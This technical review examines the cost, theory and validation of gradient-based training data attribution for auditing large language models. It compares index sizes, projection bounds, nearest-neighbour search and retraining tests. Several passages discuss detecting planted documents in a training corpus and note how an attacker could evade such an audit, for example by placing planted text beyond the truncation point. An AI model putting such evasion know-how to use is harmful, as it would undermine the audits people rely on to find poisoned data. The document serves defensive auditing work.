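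This is good evidence for comparing whole datasets, but an audit usually examines single documents. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution scores only on image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores with small classifiers and checked how well these predicted the results of retraining the largest one. They measured this with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a classifier 1,000 times smaller lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. However, 0.21 is already low, so the scores had little accuracy to lose. A better attribution method might show a larger gap between small and large classifiers.

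There is also some evidence that larger models learn from different documents than smaller ones do. As Chang and colleagues increased model size from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, the documents that TrackStar ranked highest for a fact became more likely to state it. An auditor using the smallest model would have got a different list. A small model is most likely to mislead the auditor when the behaviour appears only in the large model, because the small one may never have learned what the auditor wants to trace.

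### Recording gradients during training

Training already computes the layer inputs and error signals that attribution methods need. If the developer compressed and saved them at each step, attribution would not need a second pass over the training data. Liu and colleagues' software can attach to existing training programs, including the one that trains the OLMo models, without changes to their code.

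They report that capturing the gradients takes almost no extra time. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary training step took 89 milliseconds, compared with 146 milliseconds when the software also compared each example in the batch with a target example and dropped the worse half. They attribute the extra time mainly to the comparison and selection, which an auditor could leave until later. At frontier scale, each 1% of slowdown would add about $180,000 to the reference model's training bill. Writing the records to disk should be manageable, since a 1.9-petabyte index written over 100 days of training would require an average of only 220 megabytes per second.

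The drawback is that the recorded gradients come from an unfinished model. A document read on the first day may have mostly taught the model basic grammar, in which case its gradient is weak evidence of how the document would affect the finished model. To use these records, the auditor needs saved copies of the model from many points in training and has to compute the query's gradient on each one. A hundred copies of the reference model would take 20 terabytes in half precision, which is small compared with the index.

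AdamW-influence, one method designed for records like these, is included in Liu and colleagues' software. It estimates how the effect of one training step carries through all the later ones. It needs the optimizer's internal state from when the model read the document, so this state has to be recorded during training. Liu and colleagues tested the method on training runs of 16 steps, while the reference model would take 2.5 million steps with batches of 8 million tokens.

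The developer also has to choose the compression before training starts. Random projections allow this, but EOGP doesn't, because it takes its directions from the finished model. An auditor who arrives after training can't use this method unless the developer has recorded the gradients.

Reinforcement learning may be the best stage of training at which to record gradients, because an auditor can't recompute them later if nobody saved the model's responses. Liu and colleagues show how to attach their software to a widely used reinforcement learning program.

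### Computing fewer gradients

The other ways to cut the cost leave out part of the corpus or part of the model.

*Capabilibara*, a project that traces the capabilities of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to different kinds of text, sampled 5.7 million of the 1.26 billion unique documents in the corpus. It sorted the corpus into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and took up to 10,000 documents from each, for a total of about 10.5 billion tokens. The project puts its attribution compute at about 37,000 H200-hours. Based on the operation count, a single gradient pass over the sample should take only about 320 H200-hours, so the total probably includes many passes or a lot of other work.

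A sample like this can show which kinds of text support a behaviour, but it covers only about 0.45% of the corpus. If 100 documents were planted in the corpus, a random sample of that size would have a 64% chance of missing them all.

Shortening documents is another form of sampling. Li and colleagues cut their examples to 512 or 1,024 tokens to save compute. Keeping only the first 512 tokens of each document would roughly halve the compute for the reference model's gradient pass, but the audit would miss anything after that point. Someone planting text could easily evade the audit by putting it later in the document.

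Chang and colleagues note that earlier studies used only some of a model's layers. This reduces storage in proportion but saves less compute, because the model still has to process the whole document to make a prediction, and the error signals have to travel back from the output to the lowest layer the auditor wants. Keeping only the top quarter of the layers would take about 42% of training compute, and no choice of layers takes less than a third. Keeping only the bottom quarter saves almost nothing, because the signals have to pass through all the other layers first. The audit also misses any effect a document had on the omitted layers.

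Filtering saves far more. If a text search or a small-model scan narrows the corpus to 10,000 candidates, computing their gradients for the reference model takes 6 × 10^18 operations, or about 4.5 H100-hours ($9). However, Grosse and colleagues found that a keyword filter biases the results, and it can miss the documents that matter most. In Chang and colleagues' tests, keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding documents that stated a fact. But when they trained the model for one step on each document, TrackStar's top-ranked documents raised the probability of the right answer 2.5 times as much as those from keyword search.

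A better filter might be an index built with a small stand-in model, which can give a high rank to documents that share no words with the query. The auditor could use it to pick 10 million candidates and then compute their gradients with the full-sized model, for 0.05% of training compute, or about $9,000. The audit would still miss any important document that the small model ranked too low to make the list.

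### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data needs none of these shortcuts because there is so little of it. Li and colleagues indexed 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus in 372 H200-hours, which would cost about $750 at $2 an hour. The cost was low partly because they cut each example to 512 tokens, but indexing the full examples would still be affordable. If the reference model had 45 billion tokens of post-training data, as the Olmo 3 family does, a gradient pass over all of them would take 2.7 × 10^22 operations, which is 0.2% of training compute and would cost about $40,000.

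The index would also be small enough to fit on a few ordinary disks. At 1,000 tokens per document, it would hold 45 million records and take up about 6.5 terabytes with EOGP. LoRIF would need about 45 minutes on one processor to answer 1,000 queries. The developer could afford to rebuild the index for every new version of the model.

An auditor could also afford to cover mid-training. Olmo 3's mid-training and long-document stages together use 150 to 200 billion tokens. A gradient pass over that much text would cost the reference model's auditor up to $180,000, or about 1% of the cost of training.

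An index of these later stages can't show what the model learned in pretraining. It will return a highest-ranked document for every query, even if the behaviour came from web pages that the index doesn't cover. An auditor who finds only weak matches in the fine-tuning data may have to search the pretraining corpus, where the full gradient pass costs millions of dollars.

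## What the theorems on projection and low-rank approximation guarantee

Before paying millions of dollars for an index of compressed gradients, an auditor would want to know how much the index's scores can differ from those computed with the full gradients. Researchers have proved several bounds on this error, but the bounds are looser than they first appear, especially for rare documents.

### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

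Papers on gradient compression usually justify random projection with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a result from 1984. Take n points in a space with any number of dimensions, and choose an error ε between 0 and 1. With high probability, a suitably scaled random projection down to

m = O(log n / ε²)

dimensions keeps the distance between every pair of points within a factor of 1 ± ε. The O means "up to a constant factor", and in a standard version the constant is about 8. For the gradients of 20 billion documents and an error of 0.1, m comes to about 19,000. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so the same sketch size would do for a much larger model.

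A projection that preserves distances also roughly preserves plain dot products. But an influence score divides by curvature, and projection changes the curvature matrix as well as the gradients. For example, if two parameters have curvatures of 100 and 1 with no damping, and a document and a query both have gradient (0, 1), the influence score is 1/1 = 1. Adding the two entries of each gradient projects it to a single number. Both gradients become 1, so their lengths don't change, but the projection also adds the first parameter's curvature to the second's, giving 100 + 1 = 101. The score falls to 1/101, or about 0.01.

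### How large a sketch has to be

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works out what a projection needs to preserve influence scores. The group includes GraSS's lead author.

Without damping, the answer depends on the rank of the curvature matrix, which is the number of independent directions with non-zero curvature. If the sketch has fewer numbers than the rank, the projection must send at least one of these directions to zero. In the example above, the gradient (1, −1) adds up to 0, although its true score with itself is 1/100 + 1 = 1.01. Cases like this rule out any percentage bound on the error. If the projection sends none of these directions to zero, the scores are exact.

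When a model has more parameters than training documents, the rank is typically about the number of documents. The reference model would therefore need sketches of about 20 billion numbers. In half precision, each document's sketch would take up 40 gigabytes, a fifth of the size of the full gradient.

Damping reduces the requirement. In place of the rank, the theorem for the damped case uses the effective dimension:

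effective dimension = Σ c_i / (c_i + damping)

Here c_i is the curvature along direction i. A direction adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension if its curvature is far above the damping, and nearly 0 if it is far below. With a damping of 1, curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 give an effective dimension of 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 1.5, although the rank is 3.

Hu and colleagues prove that a random projection is accurate with probability at least 1 − δ if its size m is at least a constant times

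(effective dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε²

"Accurate" means that for every document and query,

|sketched score − true score| ≤ ε × √(S_document × S_query)

where S is a gradient's undamped self-influence, meaning its influence score with itself when the damping is zero. The theorem applies to gradients that lie within the directions where the curvature is non-zero, as the training documents' own gradients do. It covers all such gradients at once, including those of queries that nobody has thought of yet, which is what a reusable index needs.

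They also prove a matching lower bound. For some curvature matrices, a random Gaussian projection to a dimension much smaller than the effective dimension divided by ε² has a good chance of making an error of order ε. This rules out a better general theorem for random Gaussian projections. Methods that choose their directions from the data could still do better.

### Why damping helps

The proof of the damped case has four steps. Let F be the curvature matrix, λ the damping and P the projection.

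1. Write the document's gradient as F^(1/2) y and the query's as F^(1/2) z. The true score is then y · F(F + λ)^-1 z. The sketched score has the same form, with F replaced by G = F^(1/2) P^T P F^(1/2), which is the curvature as it appears through the sketch.
2. Rescale the directions so that one with curvature c has weight c/(c + λ). The weights add up to the effective dimension. By a standard result on random matrices, a projection with about (effective dimension)/ε² rows distorts the rescaled directions by at most ε/2.
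3. Undo the rescaling. In every direction, G + λ now lies between 1 − ε/2 and 1 + ε/2 times F + λ.
4. Invert both matrices. It follows that F(F + λ)^-1 and G(G + λ)^-1 differ by at most ε, so the two scores differ by at most ε times the lengths of y and z. Those lengths are the square roots of the two undamped self-influences.

The damping matters in the third step. In directions where λ is much larger than the curvature, G + λ will be close to F + λ even if the sketch approximates the curvature badly. Without damping, the sketch would have to approximate the curvature accurately in every one of these weak directions.

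### Weak influences can disappear

This theorem's error bound is additive, so it doesn't shrink when the score is small. Dividing each score by √(S_document × S_query) gives a relative score between −1 and 1, which the bound allows to be wrong by up to ε.

Suppose the reference model's effective dimension is 10,000. Leaving out the constant, an error of 0.1 requires a sketch of about

10,000 / 0.1² = 1,000,000 numbers

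per document. TrackStar's records have 65,536, which by the same formula corresponds to an error of about 0.4. An auditor who wants to separate documents with relative scores near 0.01 needs an error of perhaps 0.005, and that takes 400 million numbers, or 400 times as many. In half precision, the records for 20 billion documents would fill 16 million terabytes.

Relative scores this low are probably normal, because the scale uses the undamped self-influence while the score is damped. For example, with a damping of 1, a gradient of length 1 along a direction with curvature 0.01 has a damped score with itself of 1/1.01, or 0.99, but an undamped self-influence of 1/0.01, or 100. If ε is 0.1, the bound allows an error of 10 in a score of 0.99. Low curvature means that gradients from the rest of the corpus have only small components along that direction, so the bound is weakest for unusual documents.

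A similar calculation works for a whole corpus. If the curvature matrix is the average of each document's gradient multiplied by itself, and the gradients are linearly independent, every document's undamped self-influence equals the number of documents. Their damped self-influence equals the effective dimension on average. For the reference model, the number of documents is 20 billion and the effective dimension is 10,000, so the average document has a relative score of only 0.0000005 even with itself. At most a million documents, or 0.005% of the corpus, can therefore have a relative score above 0.1 with any query. For the others, the theorem allows an error larger than the score. The actual errors may be far smaller, because the bound covers the worst possible gradient, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

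Hu and colleagues' experiments are encouraging but small, covering three image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each. Once the sketch size reached roughly the effective dimension, the error began to fall as the theory predicts. They also found that heavy damping makes the sketching error small without making the scores more useful. They advise choosing the damping first, by testing how well the scores predict the results of retraining, and then enlarging the sketch until it is 10 to 100 times the effective dimension. With an effective dimension of 10,000, that would mean 100,000 to a million numbers per document. The 10,000 is only an illustration, because the experiments did not measure the effective dimension of any language model.

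### Factorised sketches

LoGra and the methods based on it project a layer's inputs and error signals separately, so the rows of the combined projection are no longer independent, which the proof requires. Hu and colleagues also prove a version for this case, if the layer's curvature is a product of one matrix for the inputs and one for the errors. Each side then needs its own sketch, whose size is about that side's effective dimension divided by ε². The total size is the product of the two, so it grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

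If each side has an effective dimension of 100 and the error is 0.1, each side needs about 10,000 rows. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs is already that size, so the theorem would not justify compressing it at all. In practice LoGra projects such layers down to matrices as small as 32 by 32, so the evidence for its performance has to come from experiments. Hu and colleagues argue that the extra rows are unavoidable when the two sides are treated separately, although the lower bound they prove covers only ordinary projections.

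The proofs don't extend to EK-FAC, because its correction to the curvature breaks the product structure. They also don't cover GraSS's masks. The proofs allow projections whose rows are mostly zeros, but the rows must be independent of one another, and a mask leaves the same entries out of every row.

### Queries unlike the training data

The gradient of a query about new text can point partly in directions with no curvature. The reference model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 20 billion documents, so if the curvature comes from the documents' gradients, at least 80 billion directions have none. No training document has any true influence along these directions. But a sketch mixes directions together, so it can produce a nonzero score where the true influence is zero. Hu and colleagues call this leakage.

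Suppose the curvatures are 100 and 0, and the damping is 1. A document has gradient (1, 0) and a query has gradient (0, 1), so the true score is 0. A sketch that adds the two entries turns both gradients into 1 and the curvature into 100, which gives a score of 1/101. This is also the document's true score with itself, so the sketch gives an unrelated query the same score as a perfect match.

Leakage shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the size of the sketch. But the theorem that bounds it requires a sketch size of about rank/ε², which loses the saving from effective dimension. For the reference model and an error of 0.1, the sketch would need 2 trillion numbers, 20 times the model's parameter count. This requirement may be much too pessimistic, since leakage fell quickly in the small experiments. For now, the most useful theorem covers only queries that resemble the training data,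 and an auditor investigating strange behaviour may well have queries that don't.

### Low-rank approximation and the best fixed-size summary

The error from truncating the curvature matrix, as LoRIF does in its Woodbury step, is easier to bound. Along a discarded direction with curvature c, the approximation divides by the damping instead of by c + damping. It therefore overstates that direction's contribution by a factor of

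1 + c / damping

This is why document A's score roughly doubled in the earlier example, where the curvature and the damping were both 1. To keep the factor below 1.1, the approximation must retain every direction with curvature above a tenth of the damping. Each such direction adds at least 1/11 to the effective dimension, so if the effective dimension is 10,000, there can be at most 110,000 such directions. There is no comparable bound on the error from LoRIF's other step, which replaces each document's projected gradient with a column and a row.

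EOGP's theorem instead concerns which k numbers an index should store for each document, if it can store only k and each must be a fixed weighted sum of the gradient's entries. Heo and colleagues start from half-whitened gradients, which are rescaled as in EOGP's first step so that influence is a plain dot product. For each document, they take the largest error that a query of limited size could expose. They square that error, average it over all the training documents, and look for the k weighted sums that give the lowest average.

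The best projection onto k dimensions keeps the top k principal components of the half-whitened gradients. Compression discards part of each document's vector. The error is largest when the query points along the discarded part, and it then equals that part's length. Principal component analysis minimises the average square of this length.

The working system only approximates this ideal, and its one-bit storage falls outside the theorem altogether, because a sign isn't a weighted sum.

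For audits, the more serious limitation is that the criterion averages over documents. Suppose all 20 billion half-whitened gradients have length 1, and those of 100 planted documents all point in one direction, in which no other gradient has a component. An index that drops this direction gives the planted documents a score of zero for every query, but its average squared error rises by only 100 in 20 billion, or 0.000000005. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most total squared length first, so this direction, with a total of 100, could rank below almost 200 million others.

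Judging summaries by their worst document wouldn't solve the problem. If the 20 billion gradients were all perpendicular, any linear summary that keeps a million numbers per document would lose at least 99.995% of the squared length of at least one document's gradient. A small index can be accurate for common patterns, or for rare documents that someone has already identified, but not for every document and every possible query.

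### Searching the stored sketches

Once an index exists, the auditor has to find the documents that score highest for a query. If the records already include the curvature adjustment and all have length 1, as TrackStar's do, the highest-scoring document is the one whose vector is nearest to the query's. Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades, and some methods avoid comparing the query with every record.

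Locality-sensitive hashing has the best-known guarantee. It assigns vectors to buckets so that nearby vectors tend to share a bucket, then searches only the query's buckets. With high probability, it returns a vector at most c times as far from the query as the nearest one. *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search* (Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the search time as about n^(1/c²) comparisons for n vectors, which is fewer than 400 for 20 billion records and c = 2.

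A factor of 2 is almost useless here. Two unrelated vectors of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, so the guarantee excludes unrelated documents only if the best match is within 0.71, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. To tell a document with similarity s from unrelated ones, c² can be at most 1/(1 − s), and the search takes about n^(1 − s) comparisons. For a similarity of 0.1, that is 1.9 billion comparisons, or 9% of the corpus. The hash tables would also be too large to store. *Algorithms and Hardness for Linear Algebra on Geometric Graphs* (2020) gives their size as about n^(1 + 1/c²), which is nearly 4 × 10^19 entries for a similarity of 0.1. Newer hashing methods improve on these figures, but finding weak matches still takes a lot of computation.

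Most commercial vector databases use graphs instead. Each vector links to some of its neighbours, and the search moves from link to link towards the query. These indexes are very fast in practice, but Daliri and colleagues prove that no standard version is guaranteed to be faster than a full scan, even if the auditor would accept a very distant match. Their difficult case is a set of perpendicular vectors with different lengths. Whichever vector is the target, ranking the others by their distance from it gives the same order. The search therefore visits them in the same order every time, and the vectors it has already visited don't help it find the target. Gradients of unrelated documents are also close to perpendicular, so this case may be more realistic than it looks.

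Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned popular indexes to find 99% of the 100 nearest vectors on average. Between 5% and 19% of ordinary queries still fell short of 99%. When the queries differed in kind from the stored data, such as text queries used to search for images, between 51% and 99.6% fell short. An auditor's query gradient, computed from a short answer or a behaviour score, may differ from document gradients in a similar way.

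Their own method, PQR-Search, guarantees a chosen level of completeness for each query, with a failure probability that the user sets. It randomly rotates the vectors, stores a short code for each, and uses the codes to rule out vectors that can't be among the nearest. The guarantee holds only if whoever writes the queries doesn't know the rotation. In about 4.2 million trials at the 99% level and others, on collections of up to 100 million vectors, PQR-Search missed its target 45 times. It was 26 times as fast as a full scan when processing queries in batches, although it still has to check codes from every part of the index.

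### Hardness results after October 2026

Until recently, the standard view was that no one could invent a much faster search with a strong guarantee, because of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH is about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each have at most k variables. Under SETH, for every ε above 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT with n variables in 2^((1 − ε)n) steps. Trying all the possibilities takes about 2^n steps, so this means no fixed reduction in the exponent is possible for every k.

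Rubinstein (2018) showed in *Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* that, if SETH is true, a sufficiently accurate search takes nearly as long as reading the whole dataset, even with an index. More precisely, for any polynomial limit on the time for building the index and any δ above 0, there is some accuracy 1 + ε at which no index built within that limit can answer queries in n^(1 − δ) steps, where n is the number of items in the dataset.

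In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes SETH by solving k-SAT, for any fixed k, in about 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Rubinstein's theorem is still valid, but it depends on SETH, so it no longer rules anything out.

Rubinstein's bound may still be true, because it follows from the conjecture that the Orthogonal Vectors problem takes close to n² steps. The problem is to decide whether two lists of n short vectors of zeros and ones contain a perpendicular pair, one from each list. SETH implies the conjecture, but Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that a faster algorithm for k-SAT isn't known to give a faster one for Orthogonal Vectors, and the conjecture remains open.

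*An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors* (Chen and Williams, 2018) proves that finding the approximately closest pair between two sets of points has an algorithm substantially faster than n² if and only if Orthogonal Vectors does. For an index that answers queries one at a time, it proves a similar equivalence with Partial Match, the problem of finding a stored string that fits a pattern with wildcards. Fast search at high accuracy would therefore yield a fast algorithm for the corresponding problem, and nobody has found one for either, though both problems are old.

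The evidence for the conjecture is weaker than it was. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of SETH for formulas with clauses of unlimited length has not been refuted. But in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) used AI to refute another assumption, which had supported the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors for longer vectors. Chukhin proves, without relying on any such assumption, that simple circuits with a fixed number of layers need nearly n² gates for vectors of moderate length. This is some evidence for the conjecture, but ordinary programs aren't limited to such circuits, so a faster algorithm could still exist.

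Loh and Lee's results are similarly mixed. One of their lower bounds assumes a form of SETH and is no longer supported. Another doesn't need that assumption, but it applies only to searches that have no information about a part of the index until they open it. To find all the nearest vectors with 99% probability, such a search must open at least 99% of the remaining parts on average. This limit doesn't apply to PQR-Search, because its codes contain some information about every vector.

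None of this changes what an auditor can do today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, for any input that would fit in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm is identical to trying every possibility. An auditor also has little need for fast search. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 processors could score every record in the reference model's index against 1,000 queries in about 20 minutes. A full scan never misses the highest score, so the only remaining errors are in the scores.

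### From the influence formula to retraining

All of these theorems use the damped influence score as the reference and bound an approximation's distance from it. None of them relates that score to the result of retraining the model without a document, which is what an auditor needs to know to tell whether removing the document would change the model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues list this among the questions they leave open.

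They also describe a tension between the two goals. Their proof works because damping makes low-curvature directions unimportant, so a sketch can safely lose them. But they cite recent work by Wang and colleagues suggesting that these directions may be crucial for predicting what happens when a document is removed. In the example with a curvature of 0.01, the undamped formula gives a score of 100 and the damped formula gives 0.99. A sketch that reproduces the 0.99 exactly has no error by the standard of these theorems, even if retraining would show an effect closer to 100.

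## Controlled tests against retraining and planted answers

The theorems don't establish how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining, so researchers test the scores in two kinds of experiments. In one, they change the training data, train new models and compare the results with the scores' predictions. In the other, they teach a model invented facts, so they know which documents each answer came from, and check whether an attribution method identifies those documents.

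### The linear datamodeling score

The usual retraining test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, often each containing half of it, train new models on each subset, and measure how well these models predict a query text. They predict the outcome for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its documents. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and measured outcomes, averaged over many queries.

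Suppose a method gives four documents A, B, C and D scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1 for some query:

| Subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Measured (log-probability of the query text) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | −2.0 |
| A and D | 2 | −2.6 |
| B and C | 1 | −2.4 |
| C and D | −1 | −3.0 |

The method ranks the best and worst subsets correctly but swaps the middle two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. The correlation depends only on the order, so it would be the same if all the method's scores were ten times too large.

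Li and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small, with 232,585 sequences of 512 tokens from Wikipedia as training data and 487 held-out sequences as queries. The scores below are accurate to about 0.01.

| Method | Storage (GiB) | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, with recomputed gradients | 2.1 | 0.394 |
| LoRIF, large index | 511 | 0.343 |
| LoGra, large index | 575 | 0.312 |
| TrackStar, large index | 575 | 0.262 |
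| Dot product of projected gradients | 575 | 0.058 |
| LoGra, medium index | 144 | 0.214 |
| LoRIF, medium index | 16.6 | 0.207 |
| LoRIF, small index | 4.1 | 0.139 |
| LoGra, small index | 36 | 0.137 |
| Similarity of the model's final-layer activations | 0.3 | 0.010 |

Much of the accuracy comes from adjusting for curvature. LoGra and the plain dot product use projected gradients of the same size, but LoGra also adjusts for curvature and scored over five times as high. LoRIF loses some accuracy by replacing each projected gradient with a few columns and rows. A version of its large index that kept the whole projected matrices scored 0.388, almost as high as EK-FAC, but needed 2,298 GiB. The loss is greater for the medium index, which keeps only one column and one row per layer. It scored 0.207, compared with 0.353 for a version with the whole matrices. FactGraSS, which masks most of the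 parameters, scored only 0.097 with the same storage as LoRIF's medium index.

An affordable index for a frontier model would have to compress gradients far more than LoRIF's GPT-2 indexes do. An uncompressed GPT-2 gradient takes 162 megabytes, according to Heo and colleagues, so LoRIF's large index compresses each one about 70-fold and its small index about 8,600-fold. For the reference model, EOGP would compress each 200-gigabyte gradient into a 144-kilobyte record, a 1.4-million-fold reduction. Li and colleagues' measurements on Apertus suggest that larger models' gradients may compress better, but we can't tell from the GPT-2 results whether they compress that much better.

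Choosing directions more carefully helps a lot. Heo and colleagues ran a similar test on a smaller Wikipedia dataset, giving every compression method between 12 and 1,536 kilobytes per document. With 96 kilobytes, EOGP had a higher LDS than LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF had with 1,536. With 384, its LDS was close to that of K-FAC (a simpler version of EK-FAC) with uncompressed gradients.

LDS is a weak test of how well a method scores rare documents, though. A random half of a corpus with 100 planted documents will usually contain 40 to 60 of them. A behaviour that takes only a few dozen documents to learn will appear in nearly every retrained model. The models will differ mostly for other reasons, so a method could get a high LDS while giving the planted documents meaningless scores.

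### Removing chosen documents

An auditor usually wants to know about particular documents rather than random halves of the corpus. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 sequences, then trained it again 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen sequence. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and read the data in the same order, so they differed little apart from the missing sequence.

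The rank correlation between LoRIF's scores and the measured changes was 0.397, compared with 0.365 for LoGra. This is fairly direct evidence that compressed gradients carry information about the effect of deleting a single document. But each sequence made up about a thousandth of the training data, while a document in the reference corpus is one of 20 billion. LoRIF also used the same generous amount of storage per document as in its large index.

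Li and colleagues also deleted groups of sequences from the full dataset and measured the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. For each of ten queries, they deleted the 128 sequences that LoRIF ranked highest (0.06% of the data), and perplexity on the query rose by 0.87 on average. Deleting the top 1% raised it by 2.9. When they deleted the lowest-ranked quarter of the data, perplexity fell by 4.2, even though the model had trained on less text. LoGra's results were similar, and the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error for the 128-sequence deletions.

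### Cheaper tests for larger models

Li and colleagues could not feasibly train hundreds of models with 7 or 70 billion parameters, so they tested models of those sizes with tail-patch scores, which Chang and colleagues introduced with TrackStar. A tail-patch score measures how much the probability of the answer rises when the finished model is trained for one more step on documents that a method ranked highly. Chang and colleagues take a separate step for each of the top ten documents and average the results, while Li and colleagues put the top 8 or 48 documents into a single step.

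| Model | Method | Storage (GiB) | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | LoGra | 1,639 | 0.55% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | LoRIF, small index | 81 | 0.50% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | LoRIF, large index | 647 | 0.99% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | LoGra | 1,815 | 0.18% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | LoRIF, small index | 334 | 0.26% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | LoRIF, large index | 1,335 | 0.39% |

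On GPT-2 small, methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, except for the one based on activations. That supports using tail-patch to compare gradient methods with one another, but it is less fair to other methods. For a small training step, the rise in the answer's log-probability is roughly the dot product of the query's gradient with the update, and the update comes from the documents' gradients. Gradient methods rank documents by a very similar quantity, so they have an advantage over keyword search. Tail-patch also misses any important document that a method ranked too low to test.

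Retraining was also too expensive for Heo and colleagues when they tested EOGP on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they measured how closely its rankings matched EK-FAC's. To support this choice, they checked how well agreement with EK-FAC tracked LDS across the configurations in their GPT-2 experiments. The correlation was 0.95 for agreement near the top of the ranking and 0.84 over the whole ranking.

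So a compression method that matches EK-FAC more closely will probably predict retraining better. But a method that matched EK-FAC perfectly would reproduce its errors, and EK-FAC's LDS was only 0.39 in Li and colleagues' test. EOGP might also have an unfair advantage because it starts from EK-FAC's curvature directions. Heo and colleagues partly addressed this by rescaling gradients with EK-FAC's curvature before compressing them with LoGra and GraSS, and EOGP still matched EK-FAC better.

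### Randomness between training runs

An LDS of 0.39 sounds poor, but even a perfect method may not be able to reach 1, because the starting weights and the order of the documents vary at random between training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance between runs

No attribution method can reduce the second part, because it doesn't come from the data. Suppose the average outcome varies between subsets with a variance of 1, and runs on the same subset vary with a variance of 4. A perfect prediction of the average would have a correlation of only 1/√(1 + 4) = 0.45 with single-run results. Averaging five runs per subset, as Li and colleagues did, cuts the noise variance from 4 to 0.8 and raises the limit to 1/√1.8 = 0.75.

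Ilyas and Engstrom remove the noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. They can then ask how one specific model would have turned out with different data, which is what the auditor of a released model usually wants to know. With the randomness fixed, MAGIC works back through training to compute the exact effect of slightly changing how much any document counts.

With a random 1% of the training data deleted, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions. TRAK and EK-FAC scored below 0.4 throughout and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC was less accurate with 20% of the data deleted, because the effect of a deletion doesn't grow in proportion to its size.

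This suggests that the effect of deleting a small part of the data is very predictable, at least in fine-tuning. Influence functions extrapolate from a slight change in a document's weight, and that approach works well here. Much of the error must come from the shortcuts used to reduce computation, such as looking only at the finished model and approximating its curvature. The comparison puts TRAK and EK-FAC at a disadvantage, though, because they had to predict the result of a single run and are better suited to predicting the average over many.

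MAGIC takes three to five training runs per query, which would cost $54 million to $90 million for the reference model. It also works only when small changes to the data have smooth effects, which isn't the case for many standard training processes. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest fix is to treat the model after the first few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the documents used in those steps get no score.

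In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study how removing a document changes the whole range of outcomes that randomness in training can produce. They point out that LDS tests only the average. In a toy problem, they found one data point whose removal barely moved the model's average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. This could matter for safety, because a model that scores 5 for harmfulness after every training run has the same average as one that scores 0 after half of the runs and 10 after the rest.

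They also reconsider earlier reports that influence functions can't predict the effect of removing a single document, and think the experiments were too noisy. If removing a document shifts an output by 1% of the standard deviation between runs, detecting that shift at two standard errors takes about 80,000 independent runs with the document and 80,000 without it. Li and colleagues needed far fewer because their paired runs shared most of the randomness and their dataset was tiny.

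According to a theorem in the same paper, if training settles into a local minimum, with steps that shrink over time, the true effect of slightly reweighting a document approaches the undamped influence score, apart from a component in directions with zero curvature. The minimum need not be the best or only one. However, the proof requires every non-zero curvature to stay above some fixed level, and developers stop training large models long before they settle, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a frontier model.

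### Invented facts

Retraining measures how documents affect a model, but it can't easily show whether an attribution method finds a particular group of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to test this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on made-up facts in two tasks. In one, documents describe functions that have invented names and each return a single fixed value. In the other, documents teach arbitrary rules, such as which queue a stalled vehicle should join. The model can't have learned these facts anywhere else, so its answers about a fact must come from the documents that teach it.

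The queries have a different format from the documents that teach the facts. If N documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among a method's N highest-ranked documents. Yu and colleagues changed one property of the data at a time and trained three models for each version.

On the function task with 50 facts, as the number of documents repeating each fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods, including LoGra and TrackStar, never exceeded 0.35. Even with 50 documents per fact, the corpus had only 2,500 documents, and a random ranking would have a recall of 0.02.

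Yu and colleagues then added distractors, which are documents in the same format as the queries but about irrelevant functions. TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero, and EK-FAC's fell too. Increasing the number of facts had less effect. On the rule task, which had no distractors, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

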